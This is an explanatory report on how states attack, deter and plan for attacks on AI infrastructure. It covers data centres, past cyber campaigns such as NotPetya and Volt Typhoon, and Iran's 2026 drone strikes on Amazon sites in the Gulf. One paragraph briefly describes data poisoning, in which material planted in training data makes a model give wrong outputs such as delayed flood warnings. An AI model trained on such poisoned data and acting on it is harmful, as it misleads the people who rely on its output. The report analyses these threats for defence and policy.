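# Deliberate attacks on a country's AI infrastructure, and how states deter and plan for them

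## What AI infrastructure is and the ways it can be degraded

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, power, cooling, networks, software, models and data that deliver artificial intelligence to users. Most people use it through an AI service, which is a model that a company offers over a network as a chatbot or as a programming interface that other software calls. A few companies run most of these services from a small number of very large sites, so a hostile state could hurt a whole society by attacking those sites. In *AI Sovereignty*, a study of how states compete over AI, Clancy and Naugle (2026) write that many of the risks were still "notional" when they began the work in January 2026. By March Iranian drones had hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centres, including those that housed the AI supercomputers of Yandex,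 Russia's nearest equivalent to Google.

Degradation means deliberately reducing an AI service's availability, correctness or future development, up to and including destroying the service. Following a single request helps show what can be degraded.

### One request, from screen to model and back

Suppose a clerk at a bus company gives a chatbot a council notice about roadworks and asks which of tomorrow's routes they affect. The question and notice travel over the office network to an internet provider, then along long-distance fibre (under the sea if the data centre is abroad) to a building full of computers. Serving software there checks the clerk's account and picks a group of machines with spare capacity. It splits the text into short fragments called tokens, converts them into numbers, and may fetch more data, such as the company's timetable, to add to the question.

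The numbers then go to the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once. The chips already hold the model, a huge file of numbers called weights, in memory. A big model does not fit on a single chip, so several chips share the work over a fast network inside the building. They compute the next token of the answer, add it to the text, and compute the one after that, perhaps a few hundred times. The serving software turns the tokens back into words and returns them by the route the question took, and the clerk sees the answer after a few seconds.

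All of this needs a lot of electricity. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say that one rack of AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Nearly all that power ends up as heat, which is why the newest racks use liquid cooling and some of the larger sites use 5 million gallons of water a day. Batteries and generators keep a site running during a blackout.

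AI infrastructure works only when all of these layers work. If each of the eight in the definition works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the whole works 0.999⁸, or about 99.2%, of the time, and users lose it for some 70 hours a year. Operators use duplicates to reduce this downtime. A cloud company groups its data centres in a region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power and are designed to fail independently. If each of two zones is down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. That calculation doesn't hold for a deliberate attack, because an enemy can hit both zones on the same night.

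### Training and inference

The clerk's question required inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training comes first and takes much longer. The chips process a very large body of text and compute a prediction for each next token, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. One training run can occupy more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Vogt and Kollars, and developers prefer to keep those chips close together because they have to exchange results constantly. Inference is easier to spread across sites because each customer's question can be answered independently.

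When inference stops, users notice within seconds. Service can also recover quickly, because the model's weights are a file and any site with a copy and enough idle chips can take over, though the chips are hard to find. When training stops, customers notice nothing because the existing model keeps answering. Developers save their progress at intervals, so if a copy is stored elsewhere, an interrupted run may lose only hours or days of work. But a copy can't replace damaged hardware, and the effect of losing it appears months later, when the next model is late or never arrives.

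Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its computing capacity in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined. Most of the research share, at least in 2024, went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that lost its inference sites could therefore probably move users onto its research chips, but this would slow work on its future models. Any large loss of research capacity would slow the experiments that come before a final run, so future models can suffer even if no one interrupts the run itself.

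### Three kinds of harm

An availability attack makes a service slow or unreachable. Suppose a tax office has replaced most of its telephone staff with an AI helpline, and on the last day for filing a foreign state's drones disable the data centre that runs it. Callers hear nothing, the forty remaining staff cannot cope, and the government extends the deadline. The attack causes a week of serious disruption, but everyone can see what happened.

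An integrity attack leaves a service running but makes its output wrong or untrustworthy. For example, an agent of a hostile state could tamper with the model a civil defence agency uses to translate flood warnings, so that evacuation times in one minority language are two hours later than they should be. The agency's monitoring would show no fault. It would discover the error after a flood, and then couldn't be sure its earlier warnings were correct. One way to cause such an error is data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns an error the attacker wants. Researchers have done this in experiments.

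When a country loses the capacity to build future models, the effects appear slowly. Suppose saboteurs burn down the only campus where a mid-sized country trains its own models. The country's chatbots run elsewhere, so they work normally the next morning. Three years later, its hospitals and ministries rent all their AI from foreign companies, on terms those companies set.

Clancy and Naugle focus mainly on this slow harm. They list the inputs a country needs to grow its AI (chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled staff) and point out that each takes a different amount of time to build up. A shortage of one limits the use of the rest, so a country with plenty of chips but too little power can't run all of them. A rival can try to degrade any of these inputs through physical attacks, cyber operations, economic coercion or diplomacy. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without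 numbers, so it doesn't rank the inputs. Their analysis also depends on the assumption that AI is becoming an instrument of national power.

One attack can do more than one kind of harm. The Yandex strikes immediately disrupted everyday services. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin expects them to set back Russian AI as well, because the supercomputers ran on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

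### How many people use AI, and how few companies supply it

OpenAI told reporters in late 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in December by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In July, the company said its models reached more than two million businesses, CTV News reported. Microsoft measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Its *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put that share at 17.8% worldwide for the first quarter, and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), summarising Microsoft's next report, gives 18.8% for the second. That is about a billion people, fewer than OpenAI reports for ChatGPT alone, presumably because some users fall outside the age range and some have two accounts.

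Rates of AI use vary widely between countries. The rate in the United States was 31.3% in the first quarter. The United Arab Emirates, where Iranian drones hit data centres, had the highest rate in the world in the second quarter, at 73.3%.

Between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Most businesses are small, and AI use is more common at large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper that draws on the same survey, finds that 18% of firms use AI, but the share is 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, and 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Among individuals, about 41% were using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring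 AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

None of these surveys measures how much firms depend on AI, which is what an attacker would care about. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, and sales was among the most common. The surveys count a firm that drafts sales emails with a chatbot and a bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around a model as one adopter each, although the first firm can go back to its old way of working much more easily than the bank can.

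The supply side is much more concentrated. Vogt and Kollars count more than ten thousand data centres in the world. According to TechInsights' *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, 1,297 of these were "hyperscale" in late 2025, meaning very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* traces an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity to 86 sites. Ownership is even more concentrated, as Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

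The sites are also geographically concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) finds that twenty states or metropolitan areas hold 60% of hyperscale capacity, and the top two hold 17%. Fifteen of the twenty are in the United States.

Some of this overstates how exposed AI in particular is. Hyperscale sites also do a great deal of ordinary storage and web hosting, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading developers, so losing a given site might not affect a well-known chatbot. Renting, however, increases the exposure, because several developers can depend on the same provider. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, and SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. An organisation that keeps a second AI supplier in reserve may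 therefore find that both suppliers rent from the same company. The shares listed in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) give Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 61% of the market for all cloud services, including non-AI services, in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why the sites are hard to defend

Martin names the size of data centres, their fixed locations and the tight integration of their systems as three weaknesses. The average data centre has historically covered about 100,000 square feet, which is larger than a football pitch, and AI sites can be far larger. Most data centres are above ground, and unlike bombers, they cannot be moved when a threat appears. Hiding them is also unrealistic, because Epoch AI, a research group, tracks them with satellite images and building permits. Because their systems are tightly integrated, local damage can spread, and the computers stop when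 the power or cooling fails.

Estimates of how long it takes to rebuild seem to conflict. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* gives waits for electrical transformers of more than two years in one passage and more than four in another. Both sources could be right, because a company planning a new site can order its transformers well ahead, while one whose site has just burned down has to wait behind existing orders unless a government gives it priority.

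Most American and Chinese data centres are inside their own countries' borders, which Vogt and Kollars say gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Hyperscale capacity worldwide grew by 36% in a year, or about 2.6% a month, according to Synergy Research Group. At that rate, the industry as a whole would replace the capacity of one or two lost sites within weeks. But that growth would do little to help a small country with three sites, or a bank that kept its only records in one of them.

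### Deterrence, and whom it is meant to deter

A government that cannot put air defences around every site has to reduce attackers' incentive to attack. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening serious retaliation. It works only if the defender can identify the attacker and the attacker believes the threat beforehand. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim. Interceptors and thick walls do this, and so does a backup good enough that users would barely notice the loss of a data centre.

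Governments officially designate systems such as power grids and water supplies as critical infrastructure when they judge that losing them would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. They tend to reserve their strongest protections and warnings for these systems. Because the designation is a political and legal decision, a country can depend on a service for years before any official designates it as critical.

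Proxies, terrorist groups and domestic extremists could also attack AI infrastructure. A proxy is a group that a state pays, arms or merely tolerates, which lets the state deny involvement in an attack. Vogt and Kollars expect terrorist groups to treat data centres as symbols of the West. Domestic extremists might attack a site because they hate the company that owns it, the government or AI. Any of these groups could do serious local damage, but domestic extremists are mostly a matter for the police, and threatening to retaliate against another country does nothing to deter them.

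The rest of this report focuses mainly on states. They are far more likely than other attackers to be able to strike several sites at once, sustain the attacks for weeks, and combine drones with computer intrusions and restrictions on the supply of chips. They also have economies and armed forces that a defender can threaten to deter them.

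## Attacks on civilian networks before 2026 and how governments responded

Governments formed most of their ideas about attacks on civilian systems long before AI services existed. Attackers targeted banks, ministries, shipping companies and satellite links through computer networks rather than with drones. Officials and researchers still base arguments on these cases.

### The American commission and directive, 1997–98

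In July 1996 President Clinton set up the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection to study essential systems such as electricity, telephones and payments. Fifteen months later, in *Critical Foundations* (1997), the commission reported that it had found no sign of a coming cyberattack. It was still worried, because these systems increasingly depended on one another's computers and because companies had cut spare capacity to save money, which meant many would struggle to recover from even a small disruption.

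The commissioners drew partly on Eligible Receiver, a military exercise held in the early summer of 1997. A red team, a group playing the adversary, spent three months trying to break into several hundred unclassified Defense Department networks with techniques anyone could find on the internet. The team got into many of them. Meanwhile, the exercise's controllers told participants that hackers had cut power and telephone services near certain bases. The controllers judged that the combination would have weakened the country's ability to deploy and sustain its forces. Because the power cuts were scripted, the exercise showed what the military would lose in a blackout but not how hard it would be for an enemy to cause one.

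In May 1998 President Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (White House, 1998). It defined critical infrastructure as the physical and computer-based systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government", and it gave the country five years to become able to protect them. Any interruption was to be "brief, infrequent, manageable, geographically isolated and minimally detrimental". The directive gave the FBI a new centre to issue warnings. Private owners, who held most of the systems, would take part voluntarily, and the directive reserved regulation for cases where the market had clearly failed. The Congressional Research Service (2001) later asked whether companies would be able or willing to share information with the government, and noted that nobody knew what the programme would cost.

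### Estonia, 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Riots broke out, and on 27 April junk traffic began flooding the websites of the president, parliament, ministries and newspapers, and later the banks. This was a denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of hijacked computers send requests to a site at once so that real users can't get through. The traffic peaked on 9 May, the day Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, and stopped abruptly ten days later.

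Estimates of the damage differ widely. CCDCOE's *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, records that Estonia's biggest bank closed its online service for a little over an hour and lost about $1 million. NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, from a sister centre in Riga, puts the country's total costs in the billions of euros. That is hard to believe, since Estonia's GDP was only about €16 billion that year. The defence caused some of the disruption, because Estonian operators blocked traffic from abroad, which kept sites working at home but made them unreachable from other countries.

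Nobody proved who was responsible. Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Paet, said within days that some of the traffic came from computers in Russian government agencies, but someone could have hijacked those computers too. President Toomas Hendrik Ilves pointed out that attacks stopped at exactly midnight, which suggested that someone had paid for them by the day. Russia denied involvement. According to NATO StratCom COE, computers in 175 jurisdictions were infected, and only Russia refused to help. Estonian prosecutors charged a single hacker in January 2008.

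The attacks' effects on policy were larger than the damage. NATO approved its first cyber defence policy in January 2008 and opened the Tallinn centre later that year. According to the Bertelsmann Foundation, members also began to discuss whether a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Estonia's openness about the attacks helped. Jaan Priisalu, a researcher at the Tallinn centre, says in ERR News' *Estonia's reaction to cyber attacks influenced global security policy* that people had previously discussed such attacks only behind closed doors, and some had found them embarrassing. Hybrid CoE's *Cyber deterrence* (2021) describes the approach Estonia went on to build, which combines international norms, strong defences at home and public naming of attackers. Estonia now also keeps copies of state records in a "data embassy" abroad. The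 Warsaw Institute considers NATO's better procedures the only long-term effect of the attacks.

### American banks, 2011–13

The next campaign lasted much longer. Starting in late 2011, and almost every week between September 2012 and May 2013, attackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic during business hours. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, they struck 46 companies on more than 176 days and at times cut off hundreds of thousands of customers from their online accounts. They stole no customer data. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars defending themselves, a modest sum for 46 of the country's largest companies.

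In March 2016 the department charged seven Iranians who worked for two companies sponsored by Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Prosecutors alleged that one of them had also broken into the control system of a small dam north of New York City. That access would normally have let him operate the dam's gate, but staff had disconnected the gate for maintenance. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that naming the people and countries behind such attacks "will change behavior". Iran's foreign ministry replied that the United States had produced no documentary evidence and was in no position to charge other countries' citizens, according to a statement quoted in The Iran Primer's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*.

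The charges were a weak punishment because they came almost three years after the last attack, against men whom Iran was unlikely to hand over. But they publicly provided names, dates and an account of who had paid for the work, which Estonia's investigators had never managed to do.

### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released a destructive program, later called NotPetya, through accounting software that most companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files because the hackers had kept no keys to unlock them. The attack was aimed at Ukraine, but it also infected foreign companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries and spread through their internal networks to offices and factories around the world.

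*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identifies eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the program hit directly and collects what each reported.

| Company | Reported cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales stopped for a time, and some vaccine orders went unfilled |
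| FedEx | $400 million | Its European arm, TNT, was still doing some work by hand six weeks later |
| Maersk | $300 million | Port terminals went back to paper while staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Lost sales, plus $84 million for investigating and restoring its computers |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing halted at several sites |
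| Nuance | $92 million | Disruption to its cloud dictation service for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Some sites had no email for days |
| WPP | $15 million | Loosely connected systems limited the spread |

These costs add up to about $1.8 billion. The economists also studied the companies' customers, who weren't infected but couldn't get their goods shipped or their orders filled. Compared with similar firms, these customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profit, four times as much as the companies that NotPetya hit. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. Many drew on cash and bank credit to get through the disruption, and afterwards they were more likely to find new suppliers and drop the old ones. Of the cases here, Nuance's hospitals most resemble the users of an AI service today, since they depended on a remote company's computers to turn speech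 into text.

NotPetya's total cost is usually put at $10 billion, but that figure is shaky. In a March 2026 review of public sources for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Tom Johansmeyer, who studies insurance and conflict, could trace only $4.9 billion to named victims. Even that sum includes $1.7 billion for Merck, $1 billion more than in the economists' table, because he counted insurance figures.

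Where NotPetya did the most harm depends on whether harm is measured by infections or by financial loss. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Johansmeyer uses a similar ESET figure, 75%, for Ukraine's share of infections, but he puts the country's financial loss at no more than $560 million, under 6% of the supposed total. Ukraine can have had most of the infections and little of the financial loss because an infected computer at a global shipping line costs far more than one at a Ukrainian shop.

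The British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. The Kremlin "categorically" denied it, DW reported. The White House promised "international consequences". According to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018), when a reporter asked what those would be, an official answered, "We are not going to forecast our moves." Sanctions on Russian military intelligence followed in March. The disruption NotPetya caused did not meet the standard Clinton had set in 1998, least of all the requirement that an interruption be geographically isolated.

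### Viasat, 2022

About an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022, intruders entered the network that managed home modems for KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They ordered tens of thousands of modems to overwrite part of their memory. The modems could no longer connect to the satellite, which was unharmed. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that most of the modems active in Ukraine lost their connection, along with many in the rest of Europe.

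The attack on Ukrainian internet access spilled over into Germany, France, Britain, Poland and the Czech Republic. The wind turbine maker Enercon told The Stack that it had lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe. The turbines could still generate electricity automatically, but engineers had to visit them to check for faults.

Viasat had the network largely stable within hours and fully stable within days, but that didn't help the many customers whose modems were broken. The company had to ship almost 30,000 replacements, and CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* notes that thousands of people were still offline in May.

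Governments named the attacker faster this time. On 10 May, eleven weeks after the attack, the European Union, Britain, the United States and others jointly blamed Russia. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) explicitly blamed the Russian military. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence stressed that the EU had never before jointly attributed such an attack to Russia. The EU declaration, which Norway joined and published in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), promised Ukraine more support and said the EU was considering further steps, but it announced no penalty. Russia was already under the heaviest sanctions Europe had ever imposed on it, which left little to add in response to an attack that disabled modems.

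### Volt Typhoon, 2021 to the present

In each of these cases the attackers broke something, and governments then argued about who had done it. Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States and its allies say works for the Chinese state, has caused no known outage. Those governments are alarmed by which networks the group has entered and how long it has stayed in them.

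Microsoft and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published their first findings on the hacking group Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the start of the intrusions to mid-2021. The group had entered communications, transport, utility, government and other networks on the American mainland and on Guam. Guam is a US island in the western Pacific with large air and naval bases that American forces would need in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft concluded, with only "medium confidence", that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Its public summary, *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques*, also listed espionage among the group's activities.

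By February 2024 the American agencies were more certain. The cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI stated with high confidence, in a joint advisory with their Five Eyes partners, that the group was prepositioning, or gaining hidden access to a rival's systems in peacetime to be able to disrupt them later. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years.

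The agencies wrote that Volt Typhoon's choice of targets and behaviour were "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". The hackers broke into places such as town water companies, which have very few secrets for a spy to steal. Once inside, they gathered passwords and information about the equipment that controls physical machinery, then did little except make sure they could come back. The targeting of Guam also fitted the agencies' assessment, since the island matters much more to an army planning for a conflict over Taiwan than to someone stealing industrial designs.

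This is a good argument, but it falls short of proof. The agencies have publicly inferred the hackers' purpose from their targets and conduct, and have shown no captured plan. An intelligence service might want to know how a rival's power grid works without planning to switch it off, and spying often requires the same access as sabotage. The distinction matters less to a defender, because hackers who entered a network only to look around could receive orders to sabotage it in a crisis, and its owner would have no way of knowing.

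Major General Lorna Mahlock, who led US Cyber Command's national mission force, warned in April 2024 that other states were likely to copy Volt Typhoon's method (Demarest, 2024, *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says*). Attacks on food and water deliveries, health care and defence contractors could slow an American military response. The controllers of the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver had reached much the same conclusion from a scripted scenario.

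China denied the accusation the day after the first reports, when a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called them a "collective disinformation campaign" by the Five Eyes. In 2024 China's national computer virus centre published reports arguing that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang, which American agencies had misrepresented as a state operation to win money from Congress. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans present took this as an indirect admission. If the account is right, China may have come to see some value in being found out, because access can help in a war even if it is secret, but it can deter the United States from entering one only if Washington knows about it.

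U.S. attempts to remove Volt Typhoon have had mixed results, and officials and researchers disagree about how well they worked. Early in 2024 the FBI dismantled a network of hijacked home and office routers that the hackers used to disguise their traffic. That April, Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, said she was still alarmed, according to Axios' *China's attacks on U.S. infrastructure aren't going anywhere* (2024). Officials sounded much more confident in 2025. Kristina Walter of the NSA told a conference in New York that the campaign had failed, and HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says* reports similar confidence from the FBI. The agencies said they had found and removed the hackers, who had wanted to stay hidden in case of a war over Taiwan.

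Later reports have undermined that claim. Early in 2026 Dragos, a company that investigates intrusions at utilities, reported that Volt Typhoon had kept attacking American utilities throughout 2025. It warned that victims may never discover some of the breaches (The Record, *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*). In April CISA and agencies in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere named the group again in an advisory about Chinese hackers' use of hijacked devices (Bloomberg Government, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026). In August American authorities disrupted a China-backed operation. It had used such devices for years against key industries and federal agencies, according to Jones's *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (2026).

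The most detailed evidence came in October 2026 from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen. It found that Volt Typhoon had been moving through a constantly changing chain of hijacked devices since late 2023, and had relied on it more after the FBI's operation. The hackers could assemble a new chain in under two minutes, used it for about four hours on average, and then cleaned up. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the lab has notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms, water, energy, rail, aviation and emergency services organisations. Sources told DiMolfetta (2026, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*) that Energy Department facilities were affected too. Michael Horka, who led the research, told Kapko that the system is hard to disrupt "because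 there isn’t one network to take down".

By the time the NSA declared the campaign a failure in 2025, the replacement had been running for well over a year. The officials may have been right about the networks they had cleaned, but they could not have known that they had found every compromised one, and Horka acknowledges that his own team's view is incomplete too. We also cannot infer much from a list of hundreds of victims about how many the hackers could shut down, because getting into a utility's office computers is far from being able to stop its pumps.

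*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China wants leverage in peacetime and the ability to cause disruption in war, and that the United States lacks the defences and the credible deterrent to stop it, despite the threats in its declared policy. The report recommends that companies and government share what they see of Chinese operations, and that Washington penalise China for them, make networks more resilient and rebuild the federal agencies responsible. Much of this would have been familiar to the commissioners of 1997, and Clinton's five-year deadline for protecting critical infrastructure passed in 2003.

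### The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure

States have agreed, on paper, not to carry out most of these attacks. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, recommended eleven norms for how states should behave online in peacetime. Under one, a state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that violates its obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use in providing services to the public. Later that year, the General Assembly asked all members to be guided by the norms. A working group open to every UN member endorsed them by consensus in 2021, and its successor did so again in July 2025 and agreed to set up a permanent forum for such talks.

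Governments use the norm to criticise attacks. When the EU condemned the Viasat attack, it called Russia's behaviour contrary to expectations "set by all UN Member States, including the Russian Federation". Governments can do little more with the norm at present, because it is voluntary, no court hears complaints about breaches, and no inspector checks compliance. Russia, China and the United States can each veto any Security Council measure against themselves.

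The norm's wording also gives states ways to excuse attacks. Each state decides which of its systems are critical, so a country that has not designated its AI services as critical would have a weaker complaint if someone attacked them. The norm covers only intentional damage, so a government accused of an attack like NotPetya could say it did not intend to disrupt a Danish shipping line. The reference to international law is also a problem because states disagree about what the law forbids online. Finally, the norm applies in peacetime, but the worst recent attacks have come from a country at war with its target.

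Volt Typhoon shows the largest gap in the norm. A hacker who enters a water company's network and waits has not damaged or impaired anything, so it is doubtful that he has broken the norm. Governments could agree to ban prepositioning, but it would be hard to tell apart from spying, which they all do and do not intend to give up. China is not the only country suspected of prepositioning. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied it. A state that wants to keep this option has little reason to press for a stricter rule.

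### Do such attacks achieve anything?

Researchers disagree about whether all this amounts to a serious instrument of state power or an expensive nuisance.

Those who take the threat seriously point to the cost and reach of past attacks. One malicious program aimed at Ukraine stopped vaccine production in the United States, and the customers of the companies it hit lost four times as much as the companies themselves. NATO StratCom COE adds that the attacks on Estonia coincided with cancelled orders, a consumer boycott and blocked railway lines, so considering only the cyberattacks understates the pressure on the country. That a catastrophe hasn't happened yet is also weak evidence that one can't. According to Johansmeyer's summary of the debate, the political scientist Lucas Kello makes roughly this point about the potential of cyberweapons.

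Johansmeyer takes the other side. He explains in The Loop that the database he built covers cyber disasters that cost at least $800 million each, adjusted for inflation, and leaves out attacks on single companies. It contains 24 events since 1998. Only three were offensive cyber operations, and together they cost about $40 billion. All the cyberattacks on Ukraine from 2013 to 2020 may have cost the country as little as $720 million. Maersk lost about 1% of its annual revenue to NotPetya, and Johansmeyer argues in his piece for the Irregular Warfare Initiative that the world absorbed that attack easily.

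He also estimates that NotPetya cost Russia itself perhaps $245 million, with victims there including the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. He admits that this figure rests on some fairly arbitrary guesses, but even triple that amount would be under 0.05% of Russia's economic output. If these numbers are right, the risk of damage to their own economies gives states little reason to avoid using such weapons.

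Two parts of his argument seem weak. First, he shows that Russia's losses fell well below a proposed threshold for a single economically serious event, 0.2% to 2% of a country's output. But Ukraine's output in 2017 was about $112 billion, so a loss of $560 million comes to 0.5%, which by that test makes NotPetya serious for the country it targeted. Second, he takes the lack of a strong foreign response as a sign that the harm was small. It could equally mean that Western governments were angry but had few good options against a nuclear power.

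The sceptics' better argument is that none of these attacks forced the victim to change its policy. Estonia did not move the statue back. The United States did not soften its policy towards Iran in response to the attacks on its banks' websites. Ukraine kept moving towards the West after 2017 and kept fighting after the Viasat attack. Each country recovered within hours, days or weeks and then spent more on defence.

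An attacker may, however, want to delay a military response rather than force a change of policy. If American officials have read Volt Typhoon correctly, it would be most useful to China in the first days of a war, when confusion at a port or a base could delay ships and aircraft. Even if the networks recovered quickly and the economy suffered no lasting harm, an attack could still help China greatly by delaying American forces for three days at the right moment.

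The Viasat attack is the closest thing to a test of this. Russia struck the company's satellite network an hour before invading Ukraine. The network served Ukrainian forces as well as households, and a Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, at first described a huge loss of communications. Zhora later told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him. The army relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite link as a backup.

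## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2026

The attackers in the earlier cases worked through computer networks, and most victims restored their main services within days or weeks. In 2026 Iran damaged the data centres themselves with drones and missiles, and Amazon was still replacing equipment more than six months later.

The war began in late February, when the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. Iran retaliated against the Gulf states that host American forces. Its targets included buildings of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organisations. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, calls the strikes on AWS the first publicly confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

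### The strikes, March to July

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning, but accounts differ on how. According to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, Amazon wrote at the time that a drone had struck "in close proximity" to the building. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence institute, write in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that debris from a nearby strike did the damage. Abuwasel and the digital rights group SMEX count the Bahrain site among those hit. Amazon was best placed to know, and the debris account fits its version. A near miss is weaker evidence that Iran was aiming at the building. Jarnecki and Sylvia consider it highly likely that Iran deliberately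 targeted the two UAE data centres.

Amazon described structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from putting out fires. Water can ruin computers that the explosion did not damage, so a small warhead can disable much more of a data centre than its blast destroys.

Iran attacked Bahrain again in the following weeks. SMEX reports further damage to AWS sites there in March and April, and Markovic writes that the loss of a second availability zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates the first attack on the Bahrain data centre to 30 April, which contradicts Amazon's March statement unless CNN means a different building. Iran hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain again on 21 July, this time with a missile. Satellite images showed extensive damage, and Amazon declined to comment.

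Iran's claims about other companies are less certain. It claimed to have targeted Microsoft, which denied any hits or outages. The Next Web (2026) reported that Iran also claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. The British operator Pure DC did suffer damage to one of its UAE sites. According to CNN, Iran and the United States have between them attacked at least five data centres in the region. The real number could be higher, because DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that the UAE authorities repeatedly played down the impact of Iranian drones.

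### What stopped working

AWS has three availability zones in its UAE region, and the strikes impaired two of them. Amazon designs its services to survive the loss of one. Many databases, for example, keep a copy of each record in all three zones and accept a change only when at least two copies confirm it. Such a database keeps working if one zone fails but stops if two do. The drone strikes therefore subjected customers to linked failures, which calculations leave out when they assume that zones fail independently.

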